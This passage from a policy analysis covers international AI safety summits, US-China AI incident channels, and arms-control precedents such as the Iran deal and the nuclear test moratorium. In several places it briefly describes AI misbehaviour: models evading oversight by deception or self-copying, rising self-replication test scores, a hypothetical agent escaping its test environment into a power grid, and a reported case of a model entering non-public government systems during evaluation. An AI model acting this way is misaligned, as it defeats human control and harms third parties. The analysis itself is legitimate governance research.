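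Ministers were more specific in Seoul, where they planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer added safeguards. Their examples were a model that gave terrorists meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons and a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. They hoped to have proposals by the next summit, in France. But the French organisers broadened the agenda to jobs, energy use and access to AI, and governments left Paris without agreeing on any thresholds.

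The companies' promises in Seoul had more effect than the ministers' plan. Sixteen developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. About a dozen companies had frameworks by early 2026, by Williams and Freund's count. Anthropic and a few others had one before the Seoul summit, but the summit gave the rest a public deadline. California then made publication compulsory for the largest developers, which gave that part of the promise legal force.

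The promise to stop has held up less well. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which seems inconsistent with what it had agreed to in Seoul. The host governments had no way to enforce that agreement.

The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The text is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, with sections on skills, access to computing power, energy efficiency and economic growth. Its signatories call for AI that is secure, trustworthy and robust, but any steps to achieve this are voluntary. Companies separately committed in New Delhi to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These commitments may well be worth having, but they do not address engineered pandemics or loss of control. The American signature is therefore weak evidence of a change of mind, particularly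 as Kratsios rejected global governance of AI altogether at the same summit.

### The refusals in Paris

Vice President Vance told the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", but conceded that some safety concerns remained valid. Much of the speech was about other matters, including the burden of European digital rules on American companies and the danger of buying AI infrastructure from authoritarian states.

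The United States and the UK then both declined to sign the declaration, but for nearly opposite reasons, and at least one of the refusals was not a vote against AI safety. Vance wanted governments to regulate less. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security.

The Paris declaration contained no protection against catastrophe, so neither refusal to sign it removed any. In the formula used earlier, R(after) − R(kept) was about zero for the declaration itself.

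The speech may have mattered more than the missing signature. Governments and companies could now expect the United States to oppose strict rules for frontier developers and to support companies that resisted them. It is hard to establish how far this changed anyone's decisions, and the systemic-risk duties in the EU's AI Act still took effect on schedule six months later.

### The UK institute after its renaming

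Three days after the Paris summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also set up a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse of AI.

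The narrower remit left out little that was relevant to catastrophe, and the institute kept working on loss of control even though its new name suggests hostile people more than misbehaving machines. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, initially a £15 million fund, for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, included tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself on to other computers, one of the dangers that ministers had listed in Seoul. Models' success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests used simplified, controlled settings, so the result does not mean that models could spread freely across the internet.

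The institute has no statutory right to examine models, however, and relies on developers to give it access. A British government that lost interest could close the institute or cut its budget without repealing a law.

### The safety report and the January exits

The United States declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. TIME reported this when the report came out in February, and Bengio confirmed it. American officials had commented on earlier drafts but did not want their country listed among the more than 30 governments and organisations supporting the final version. The US had backed the first full edition, published in January 2025.

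The practical loss was small. The report summarises research and makes no policy recommendations, so backing it creates no duties, and governments can read it without backing it. American researchers helped to write it. The harm is more political. When a minister elsewhere cites the report to justify a safety rule, opponents can answer that the country with the leading developers did not back it.

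None of the 66 international bodies that the US withdrew from in January 2026 works mainly on AI. The closest are the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their defences against hacking; the Freedom Online Coalition, whose members have issued statements on AI and human rights; and the United Nations University, which does some research on AI. The US stayed in the OECD, whose AI principles it had helped to write, and in the network of national AI testing institutes.

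The United States showed its opposition to a UN role in February 2026, when the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. By contrast, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, though Beijing was also willing to keep talking to Washington directly.

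### How the US and China stopped talking and started again

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, but officials met only once, in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls on chips. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a similar mismatch, in which China saw the talks as another way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

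Biden and Xi reached their one substantive understanding in Lima in November 2024, when both affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty and set up no inspections. As far as anyone knows, neither country planned to hand that decision to AI, so the statement mainly ruled out something they might be tempted to do later. A country that fears a sudden strike on its leaders might otherwise consider letting a machine retaliate for them.

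The contacts then lapsed without an announcement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and that they had shown little interest (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Because the arrangement was informal, with no text to revoke or budget to cut, an indifferent government could end it just by not scheduling the next meeting.

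Anthropic's Mythos model changed the administration's views on talks with China and on government testing at about the same time. By May 2026, before Trump's visit to Beijing, officials from both countries were quietly discussing an emergency channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim at best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor. The two governments can share that goal fairly easily, since neither wants a criminal group to be able to attack its banks.

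In September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue during a round of trade negotiations, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the White House later that month, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on it, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

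Each government then published its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares the two. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with an exchange "in November 2026". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026), but the Chinese text did not use it. Since the two governments use different names for the subject, they may also disagree about which incidents it covers.

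### Whether the November exchange took place

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is less clear whether the promised exchange between officials happened. Bessent had said beforehand that a dialogue in Shenzhen would cover methods of testing models and a direct channel for alerting the other side to incidents, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By early December, there seems to have been no report of a separate session and no sign that the channel was working.

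Most of what is known about the leaders' agreement comes from American descriptions. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that sought to control or suppress AI.

Bessent described a more definite result the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both phrases, which don't mean quite the same thing. A drone that chooses and attacks a single vehicle would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. "Involved"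 could also describe either an officer who approves each strike or one who only watches a screen. Still, the understanding covers much more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. It also resembles the limit on autonomous warfare that the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic nine months earlier.

Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an incident channel can do in a crisis

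An incident channel is a fixed way for one government to tell another quickly that something has gone wrong with an AI system. It is meant to prevent misunderstanding. For example, an AI agent being tested by an American company might break out of its test environment and start entering computers that run the power grid in a Chinese province. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American addresses and have no way of knowing that nobody ordered it. If relations were already tense, their superiors might take it for the start of an attack and retaliate.

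With a working channel, American officials could report within the hour that the intrusion was an accident, name the model and say what the company was doing to stop it. They could pass on technical details, such as the accounts and addresses the agent was using, so that Chinese engineers could block it. China could ask questions and check some of the answers against its own records. If the intrusions stopped when the Americans said they would, that would also be evidence that the explanation was true.

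The scenario is less far-fetched than it was a year or two ago. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The news site EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, mentions the episode alongside its account of the planned channel. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack, but a Chinese ministry might have reacted differently.

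In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. This agreement is closer to what an AI channel needs than the more famous hotline they set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, because it established in advance what kind of event required a message.

The United States and China have yet to take that step in public. EconoTimes found no statement on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack. The criteria are harder to write for AI than for nuclear weapons because nuclear accidents are rare and unmistakable, while AI systems misbehave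 in small ways every day. A government that reported every incident would soon find its messages ignored.

Reversing domestic policy can also weaken an international arrangement that hasn't itself changed, because a government can't report what it doesn't know. Since Biden's order was revoked, federal officials have depended largely on voluntary disclosure. Incident reports under SB 53 go to California, which would have to pass the news to Washington before anyone could warn Beijing.

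Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy propose a lightweight but formal mechanism for notification and sharing information in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They think it is more politically feasible than it looks, but worry that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier bilateral mechanisms. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Washington should reject any deal that relaxes chip export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. A more basic objection, which Semafor reported in May, is that talks with Beijing could backfire. For instance, a state could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Officials should therefore be cautious about believing a message, but without one they would face the same uncertainty with less information.

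### If the channel went silent

China has cut off contact with Washington before, usually to protest against something unrelated to the talks themselves. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several military dialogues and suspended climate talks. In February 2023, hours after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries did not agree to restore high-level military contacts until that November. If Beijing regards the AI dialogue as a pillar of the wider relationship, as it did in 2024, it might suspend that too, most likely in a period of tension, when an accident would be most dangerous.

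The American side is no more dependable. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but his term ends in January 2029, and his administration had let the previous dialogue lapse. The new dialogue began within trade negotiations, and the trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027. It is mildly encouraging that Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting even though Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips three days earlier.

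Invented figures can again illustrate the stakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance over some period that an AI accident will look like an attack to the other side, and that such an accident leads to war 2% of the time without a channel and 1% of the time with one. The channel then lowers the chance of war by 0.1 percentage points (10% × 1 percentage point). That reduction is small, but war would do so much harm, and the channel costs so little to run, that it would be worth keeping.

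Now suppose that the channel exists but one side has stopped answering. Officials who would not have expected a message without a channel may now read the silence as a sign of guilt. The chance that an accident leads to war might rise to 3%, higher than if the two countries had never had a channel. The obvious precaution is to use the channel regularly. Washington and Moscow test their hotline every hour, so either side would notice a failure long before it mattered. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in the title of their essay that before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". A conversation between presidents every couple of months gives little practice to the officials who would have to handle an accident.

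### A retreat from safety, or a change of vocabulary?

On one reading of these three years, governments first admitted that AI could cause a catastrophe and then lost interest. The summits and the British and American institutes have dropped "safety" from their names. The international network of institutes, founded in 2024, did the same in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments never set the thresholds they had planned in Seoul, and the United States declined to endorse a review of the science.

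On the other reading, officials described the work differently but continued it. The term "security" appeals to governments that distrust regulation, and it covers most of what a biosecurity or cybersecurity expert would want from a testing institute. The UK fits this reading well, since its institute kept studying even the risks that its new name doesn't suggest. The renewed contact with China also fits, because an administration that had mocked talk of safety agreed to a channel for AI accidents once the subject was security and incidents.

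The United States fits this pattern only in part. The country's reporting duty ended, and its testing centre lost influence and stopped publishing its research. The summits look more like a retreat, because no later declaration took up the Seoul ministers' unfinished work under another name.

A change of vocabulary can also change what officials do. In November 2026, the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration on protecting the supply chains that AI depends on. *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) placed it in the context of competition with China. The signatories can fairly call this AI security, but the declaration does nothing about a model that helps make a pathogen or escapes its developer. Officials who work on security policy start from an adversary, so they will tend to ask first what a rival's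 AI might do. Loss of control does not require an adversary, and the first system to escape might come from a trusted domestic company.

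## The Iran nuclear deal: what followed when a new US government left

The closest precedent for a state leaving an AI agreement with numerical limits and inspections is the US withdrawal from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which President Barack Obama had negotiated. His successor, Donald Trump, withdrew in May 2018, during his first term, while inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits.

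### How the deal worked

Iran made the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions.

The deal's most important limits were on enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to between 3% and 5% for most power stations and about 90% for a bomb. Iran could enrich uranium to at most 3.67%, keep at most 202.8 kg of it, and run at most 5,060 centrifuges of an old design at its main plant in Natanz. Iran also stopped enriching uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain.

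The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored Iran's compliance. Its inspectors could enter the enrichment plants daily, read enrichment levels from online monitors and track centrifuge parts from manufacture onwards. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit sites a country has not declared as nuclear. The agency estimated the cost of this work at €9.2 million a year.

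Negotiators judged the limits largely by breakout time, the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024) take that amount to be 25 kg in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*. At 90% enrichment, this contains 22.5 kg of uranium-235. Iran's entire permitted stock contained about 7.4 kg (3.67% of 202.8 kg), so Iran would have had to enrich a lot of fresh uranium on a few thousand slow centrifuges. The Obama administration estimated that this would take about a year, compared with two or three months before the deal. Building a usable weapon would have taken longer.

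Inspectors would probably have noticed a breakout within days or weeks, so other governments would have had months of that year left to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack.

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning. Reaching 3.67% takes roughly 70% of the effort needed to get from natural uranium to 90%, and reaching 60% takes about 99%. A country with a stock of 60% uranium therefore has a very short breakout time, even with few centrifuges.

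### Why Trump could leave so easily

The deal had stricter inspections than most ratified treaties, but it was a political commitment that none of the governments had signed as a treaty, and its legal form was hardly stronger than a summit declaration. Obama never submitted it to the Senate for ratification, where it would have failed, since majorities in both chambers of Congress opposed it. American sanctions laws stayed on the books, and the president waived them at regular intervals. To leave, Trump only had to stop issuing the waivers. A UN Security Council resolution endorsing the deal did not stop him.

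Trump announced the exit on 8 May 2018. He objected that the deal's main limits would expire, that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups, and that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites. He also accused Iran of lying about its nuclear ambitions, citing documents that Israel had taken from an archive in Tehran. He said he would reimpose sanctions at "the highest level".

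The next day Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, confirmed that Iran was implementing its commitments and called the inspections "the world's most robust nuclear verification regime", according to UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018). Two weeks later, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018) reported that Iran had not enriched uranium above 3.67%, that its stock of enriched uranium was 123.9 kg, and that inspectors had visited every site they needed to see.

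The IAEA did not fully clear Iran. In its May report, the agency suggested that "timely and proactive cooperation" over access would increase confidence, which it had not said in its February report. It was also still evaluating whether Iran had undeclared material. But Trump's main objections did not depend on the inspectors' findings, because they would have applied even if Iran had observed every limit.

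### Fourteen months within the limits

Iran stayed within the deal's main limits for almost 14 months after the United States left, while European governments tried and largely failed to protect its trade from American sanctions. A year after the exit, inspectors could still visit every site they needed to, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's report of May 2019, quoted in Arms Control Law's *May 31, 2019 IAEA Director General’s Report on Verification of UNSCR 2231* (2019).

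In July 2019 Iran exceeded the stockpile limit and then the enrichment limit, announcing each step and offering to reverse it in return for sanctions relief. In January 2021 it began enriching to 20%. In February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that made its centrifuges. In April it began enriching to 60%.

By then Joe Biden was president and wanted to restore the deal. His predecessor had left it by his own decision, but Biden could not restore it alone, and talks failed in 2022. One obstacle was that Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which Biden could not give. Iran had also gained experience with advanced centrifuges, which it could not unlearn.

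### Before and after

The figures for June 2025 come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) and describe Iran's position just before Israel and the United States attacked. The IAEA does not publish breakout times. The 2018 estimate comes from the Obama administration and the 2025 estimate from the US Defense Intelligence Agency.

| | May 2018 | June 2025, before the attacks | November 2026 |
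|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment level | 3.67% | 60% | Unknown |
| Total enriched uranium | 123.9 kg | 9,874.9 kg | Unknown |
| Uranium enriched to as much as 60% | None | 440.9 kg | Unaccounted for |
| Breakout time | About a year | Probably less than a week | Unknown |
| Inspectors' access | Daily at enrichment plants on request; centrifuge workshops; undeclared sites | Declared nuclear sites | One power station |

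In June 2025, Iran's total stock of enriched uranium was almost 49 times the deal's limit. The most dangerous part was the 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported an estimate that this could be enough for as many as 10 bombs. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb, and in March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that it was not building one.

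### The attacks and the loss of inspection

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran must observe that agreement as a member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whether or not the 2015 deal exists. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

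Inspectors have still not seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told the agency about on 12 June. They were due to visit on the 13th, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Attempts to restore inspections have failed. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September 2025. But UN sanctions returned later that month at the request of Britain, France and Germany, and Iran ended the Cairo arrangement in November. On 28 February 2026, two days after a round of US-Iranian talks in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and this time the conflict spread across the region.

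In June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and waived American-backed sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The ceasefire broke down in July. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) treats the memorandum as the end of the war, but Reuters still described the war as unfinished in October. On 12 November, Trump said the United States did not need a deal with Iran.

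Each side blames the other for the inspectors' absence. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and argued that no technical obstacle prevented a return. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador to the agency responded that blaming his country reversed cause and effect. He has a point about the immediate cause, because the agency stopped work when Iran was bombed. But Iran ended the broader inspections in 2021, and its safeguards agreement does not allow it to suspend the rest.

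### Would it have happened anyway?

Critics of the deal argue that the exit only hastened an expansion of Iran's enrichment that was already coming, because the limits were temporary. The cap on centrifuges would have begun to lift in January 2026, and the caps on enrichment and stockpiles in January 2031. Iran could then have legally built a large enrichment industry, with a breakout time of weeks. Defenders reply that Iran enriched uranium to 60% almost ten years before the enrichment cap was due to expire. Some of the monitoring would also have lasted 20 or 25 years, and governments could have used the time to negotiate a successor. The exit therefore lost about a decade of restraint, though probably not a permanent solution.

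The deal did not cover missiles, as critics rightly say, and Iran fired hundreds of them at Israel in 2024 and 2025. But leaving the deal did not limit them either. The deal's defenders had never claimed it would settle every dispute with Iran, and a missile is much more dangerous if it can carry a nuclear warhead.

The critics have a better argument in Iran's hidden nuclear work. In June 2025 the board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. Iran had therefore not told inspectors everything, even though it had observed the deal's caps. However, the agency traced much of this work to a programme that ended in the early 2000s, and the Additional Protocol was the agency's best way to investigate such places. Iran stopped applying the protocol after the American exit, which made hidden work harder to find.

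Other events also pushed Iran further beyond the deal's limits. In January 2020, two days after the United States killed one of its top generals, Iran announced that it would no longer observe any limit on enrichment. Its parliament ordered enrichment to 20% after a leading nuclear scientist was assassinated, and Iran moved to 60% after sabotage at Natanz. Iran might have reacted to some of these events even if the United States had stayed in the deal. But it had observed the main limits for more than three years, including the 14 months after the US exit, and when it first exceeded them, it gave the sanctions as its reason. The exit was probably necessary for the stockpile's rapid growth between 2019 and 2025, but not sufficient.

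Supporters of the exit also expected pressure to produce a better deal, which it has not yet done. Bogage (2026) reported in *Exclusive-In interview, US Vice President Vance says Iran must cut enrichment* that Vance was asking for a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity, which the 2015 deal had already secured. The June memorandum also traded nuclear restraint for sanctions relief, much as Obama's deal had.

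Supporters can answer that the attacks wrecked plants that the deal would have left standing. That makes it harder to tell whether R(after) is higher than R(kept) for the period since June 2025. Iran's known capacity is much smaller than it was under the deal, but nobody outside Iran can say where its most dangerous material is. Because uranium enriched to 60% needs so little further enrichment, a small hidden plant could turn it into material for a bomb.

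### What carries over to AI

A numerical limit makes a reversal easy to see. When Iran enriched uranium beyond the deal's 3.67% limit, nobody disputed that it had exceeded the limit, and other governments could watch each further step. A cap on the compute used to train a model could make reversals just as visible if inspectors were able to measure that compute. But unlike the enrichment limit, a fixed compute cap would become less restrictive over time, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same compute. A state could therefore become more dangerous while staying below the cap.

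Losing inspections would probably do at least as much harm with AI as it did with Iran. In Iran, the IAEA lost what it calls "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what a country has and where it is. Inspectors who return after a gap can count the centrifuges, but they can't be sure how many Iran made while they were away. If a state excluded inspectors from its data centres for two years and then readmitted them, they could count the chips but might not be able to establish which models the state had trained or where it had sent them. Any new agreement would then have to rely on guesses about those models.

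Iran's delay is mildly encouraging because it shows that the other parties to an agreement may not abandon their limits as soon as one leaves. But Iran had a reason to wait, since it hoped Europe would make up for the lost trade, and it needed years to build up its stock of enriched uranium. A rival that already had its chips could move much faster if an AI pause ended. The enrichment limits also didn't apply to the United States. If it left an AI agreement with China, it would free both countries from their limits, and both might then race.

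The biggest difference from an AI agreement is that uranium is a physical material, while model weights are files. Enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make, and the IAEA could estimate Iran's stock to a tenth of a kilogram. Moving it requires vehicles, and the agency became worried about Isfahan partly because satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored enriched uranium. A state can copy model weights to another country without any visible movement and still have the original. Iran could give up most of the advantage it had gained by diluting its uranium under inspection, but a state that deleted a forbidden model in front of inspectors might have kept a copy. That state could also use the model immediately, whereas Iran would still have to turn its uranium into a weapon.

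Advanced chips and large data centres are more like centrifuges because they are expensive, come from few manufacturers and are hard to hide. Inspectors of an AI agreement would therefore have to focus on the hardware and catch a violation before training finished.

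## Arms limits that ended: the nuclear test moratorium, the naval treaties and later exits

Iran kept to the main limits of its nuclear deal for almost 14 months after the United States left. The end of an informal halt to nuclear testing was more abrupt. The Soviet Union broke it in 1961 and carried out more tests in the next four months than in any earlier year. Japan gave two years' notice before it left the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, then built the largest battleships in history. But no comparable rush immediately followed the American exit from a missile-defence treaty in 2002 or the expiry of the last US-Russian nuclear treaty in 2026.

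### The informal halt of 1958

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout from the tests alarmed people around the world, especially after an American explosion in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it was stopping its tests. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons.

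The day after the scientists finished their report, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The year would begin on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open. All three countries hurried to test before then. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, up from 32 in 1957.

The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing in the autumn, kept testing for a few days after the talks opened. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said that this freed the United States from its offer to stop testing, but he continued the halt.

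The commitments then became looser. The United States extended its halt to the end of 1959, and the Soviet Union said it would not test until somebody else did, as Time magazine reported. That December, Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, said the United States was "free to resume" testing and promised only to announce any resumption in advance. The halt now depended on two unilateral statements and had no inspectors. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Even so, none of the other three nuclear powers tested again until September 1961.

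### How the Soviet Union prepared

The moratorium covered explosions but not preparations for them. At a meeting recorded in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, a US official, Dr. Scoville, said he thought Soviet design work had continued vigorously since 1958, logistical preparations had begun in the spring of 1961, and the heavy build-up in the north had probably started in July.

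The Americans had made plans too. In *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, Defence Secretary McElroy told the president that he had ordered preparations for a small series of tests from February 1960 and a larger one by mid-year.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, summoned his nuclear scientists to the Kremlin on 10 July 1961 and told them that testing would resume that autumn. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes how the physicist Andrei Sakharov infuriated Khrushchev by objecting that more tests were unnecessary. Someone at the meeting proposed a 100-megaton bomb (equivalent to 100 million tons of TNT), and the scientists built it in four months. They were able to do this partly because they had a more efficient type of warhead, first tested in 1958, and an enormous bomb casing left over from a project abandoned before the test moratorium.

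The Soviet government announced on 30 August that it would resume testing. Time's *Russia*, published that September, reported that the first explosion came 49 hours after the news reached Muscovites. The U.S. State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an intelligence estimate written a week later, concluded that the Soviet Union had been preparing its test sites for many months and had probably decided in late July to use them. Wellerstein's account of the Kremlin meeting puts the decision at least two weeks earlier.

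### The surge of 1961 and 1962

The yearly totals in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* show how sharply testing rebounded:

| Nuclear tests | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 | 47 |
| Soviet Union | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 79 | 0 |

More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. The Soviet tests were also unusually large. In *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, Norris and Cochran estimate that the Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962 released 220 megatons, or 77% of the energy of all Soviet tests over 41 years. The giant bomb of 30 October 1961 alone released 50 megatons, after Sakharov had halved its power to reduce the fallout.

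The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September 1961, two weeks after the Soviet Union began testing again, but waited until the following April to test in the atmosphere. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found that the British government was very reluctant to resume and that neither the armed forces nor atomic scientists lobbied strongly for tests. Britain still agreed to resume testing and let the Americans use its site at Christmas Island.

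A rough calculation suggests that the halt only postponed Soviet tests. At its 1958 rate of 34 tests a year, the Soviet Union would have carried out 136 from 1959 to 1962, and it carried out 138. The United States would have carried out 308 at its 1958 rate, but it carried out 106. Both projections are probably too high, because the approaching halt had inflated the 1958 totals. If so, the Soviet Union may have tested more over those four years than it would have without a halt, while the United States still tested less.

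In his address to the nation, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (The White House, 1962), President John F. Kennedy said that the Soviet tests had produced substantial gains, particularly in light but powerful warheads. They had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, but he said another series might if the United States made no further progress. He also thought that a closed society could prepare for tests in secret more easily, because top scientists in a free society would not spend years preparing an experiment that might never take place. Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer "an uninspected moratorium".

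The tests also did direct harm. Sakharov had calculated in 1958 that each megaton, even from a relatively clean bomb, would cause about 6,600 early deaths over the next 8,000 years through the radioactive carbon it added to the atmosphere. On that estimate, the Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962 would eventually kill about 1.5 million people. Scientists still debate the effects of such low doses, and nobody could identify the victims among the billions who will live over that period. But if Sakharov was roughly right, the end of the moratorium contributed to deaths on a catastrophic scale without any war.

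### The partial ban of 1963

The three governments reached a treaty less than two years after the halt collapsed, although its collapse had added to the distrust between them. They had come closest to a complete ban in the spring of 1960, but the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane that May, and the talks stalled. The main obstacle was underground testing, because a small explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider five or six visits a year, but Khrushchev would accept no more than three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

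The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made them more eager to reach an agreement. They gave up on banning underground tests, and on 5 August 1963 they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Governments could detect those explosions from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors on foreign soil.

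The new treaty was narrower than the informal halt, but it lasted much longer. It ended atmospheric testing by the three signatories, although France and China carried out atmospheric tests for years afterwards. It did little to slow weapons development, because the superpowers tested underground. Kennedy had insisted on a limit that each side could check, and fallout was the easiest part to check. An AI agreement negotiated after an earlier one collapsed might be similarly limited. Governments could perhaps agree to restrict very large data centres, which are hard to hide, but not smaller training runs.

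### The naval treaties

The naval treaties gave far more warning of their end. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to restrict their capital ships, which meant battleships and battlecruisers. The text, in the Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these limits:

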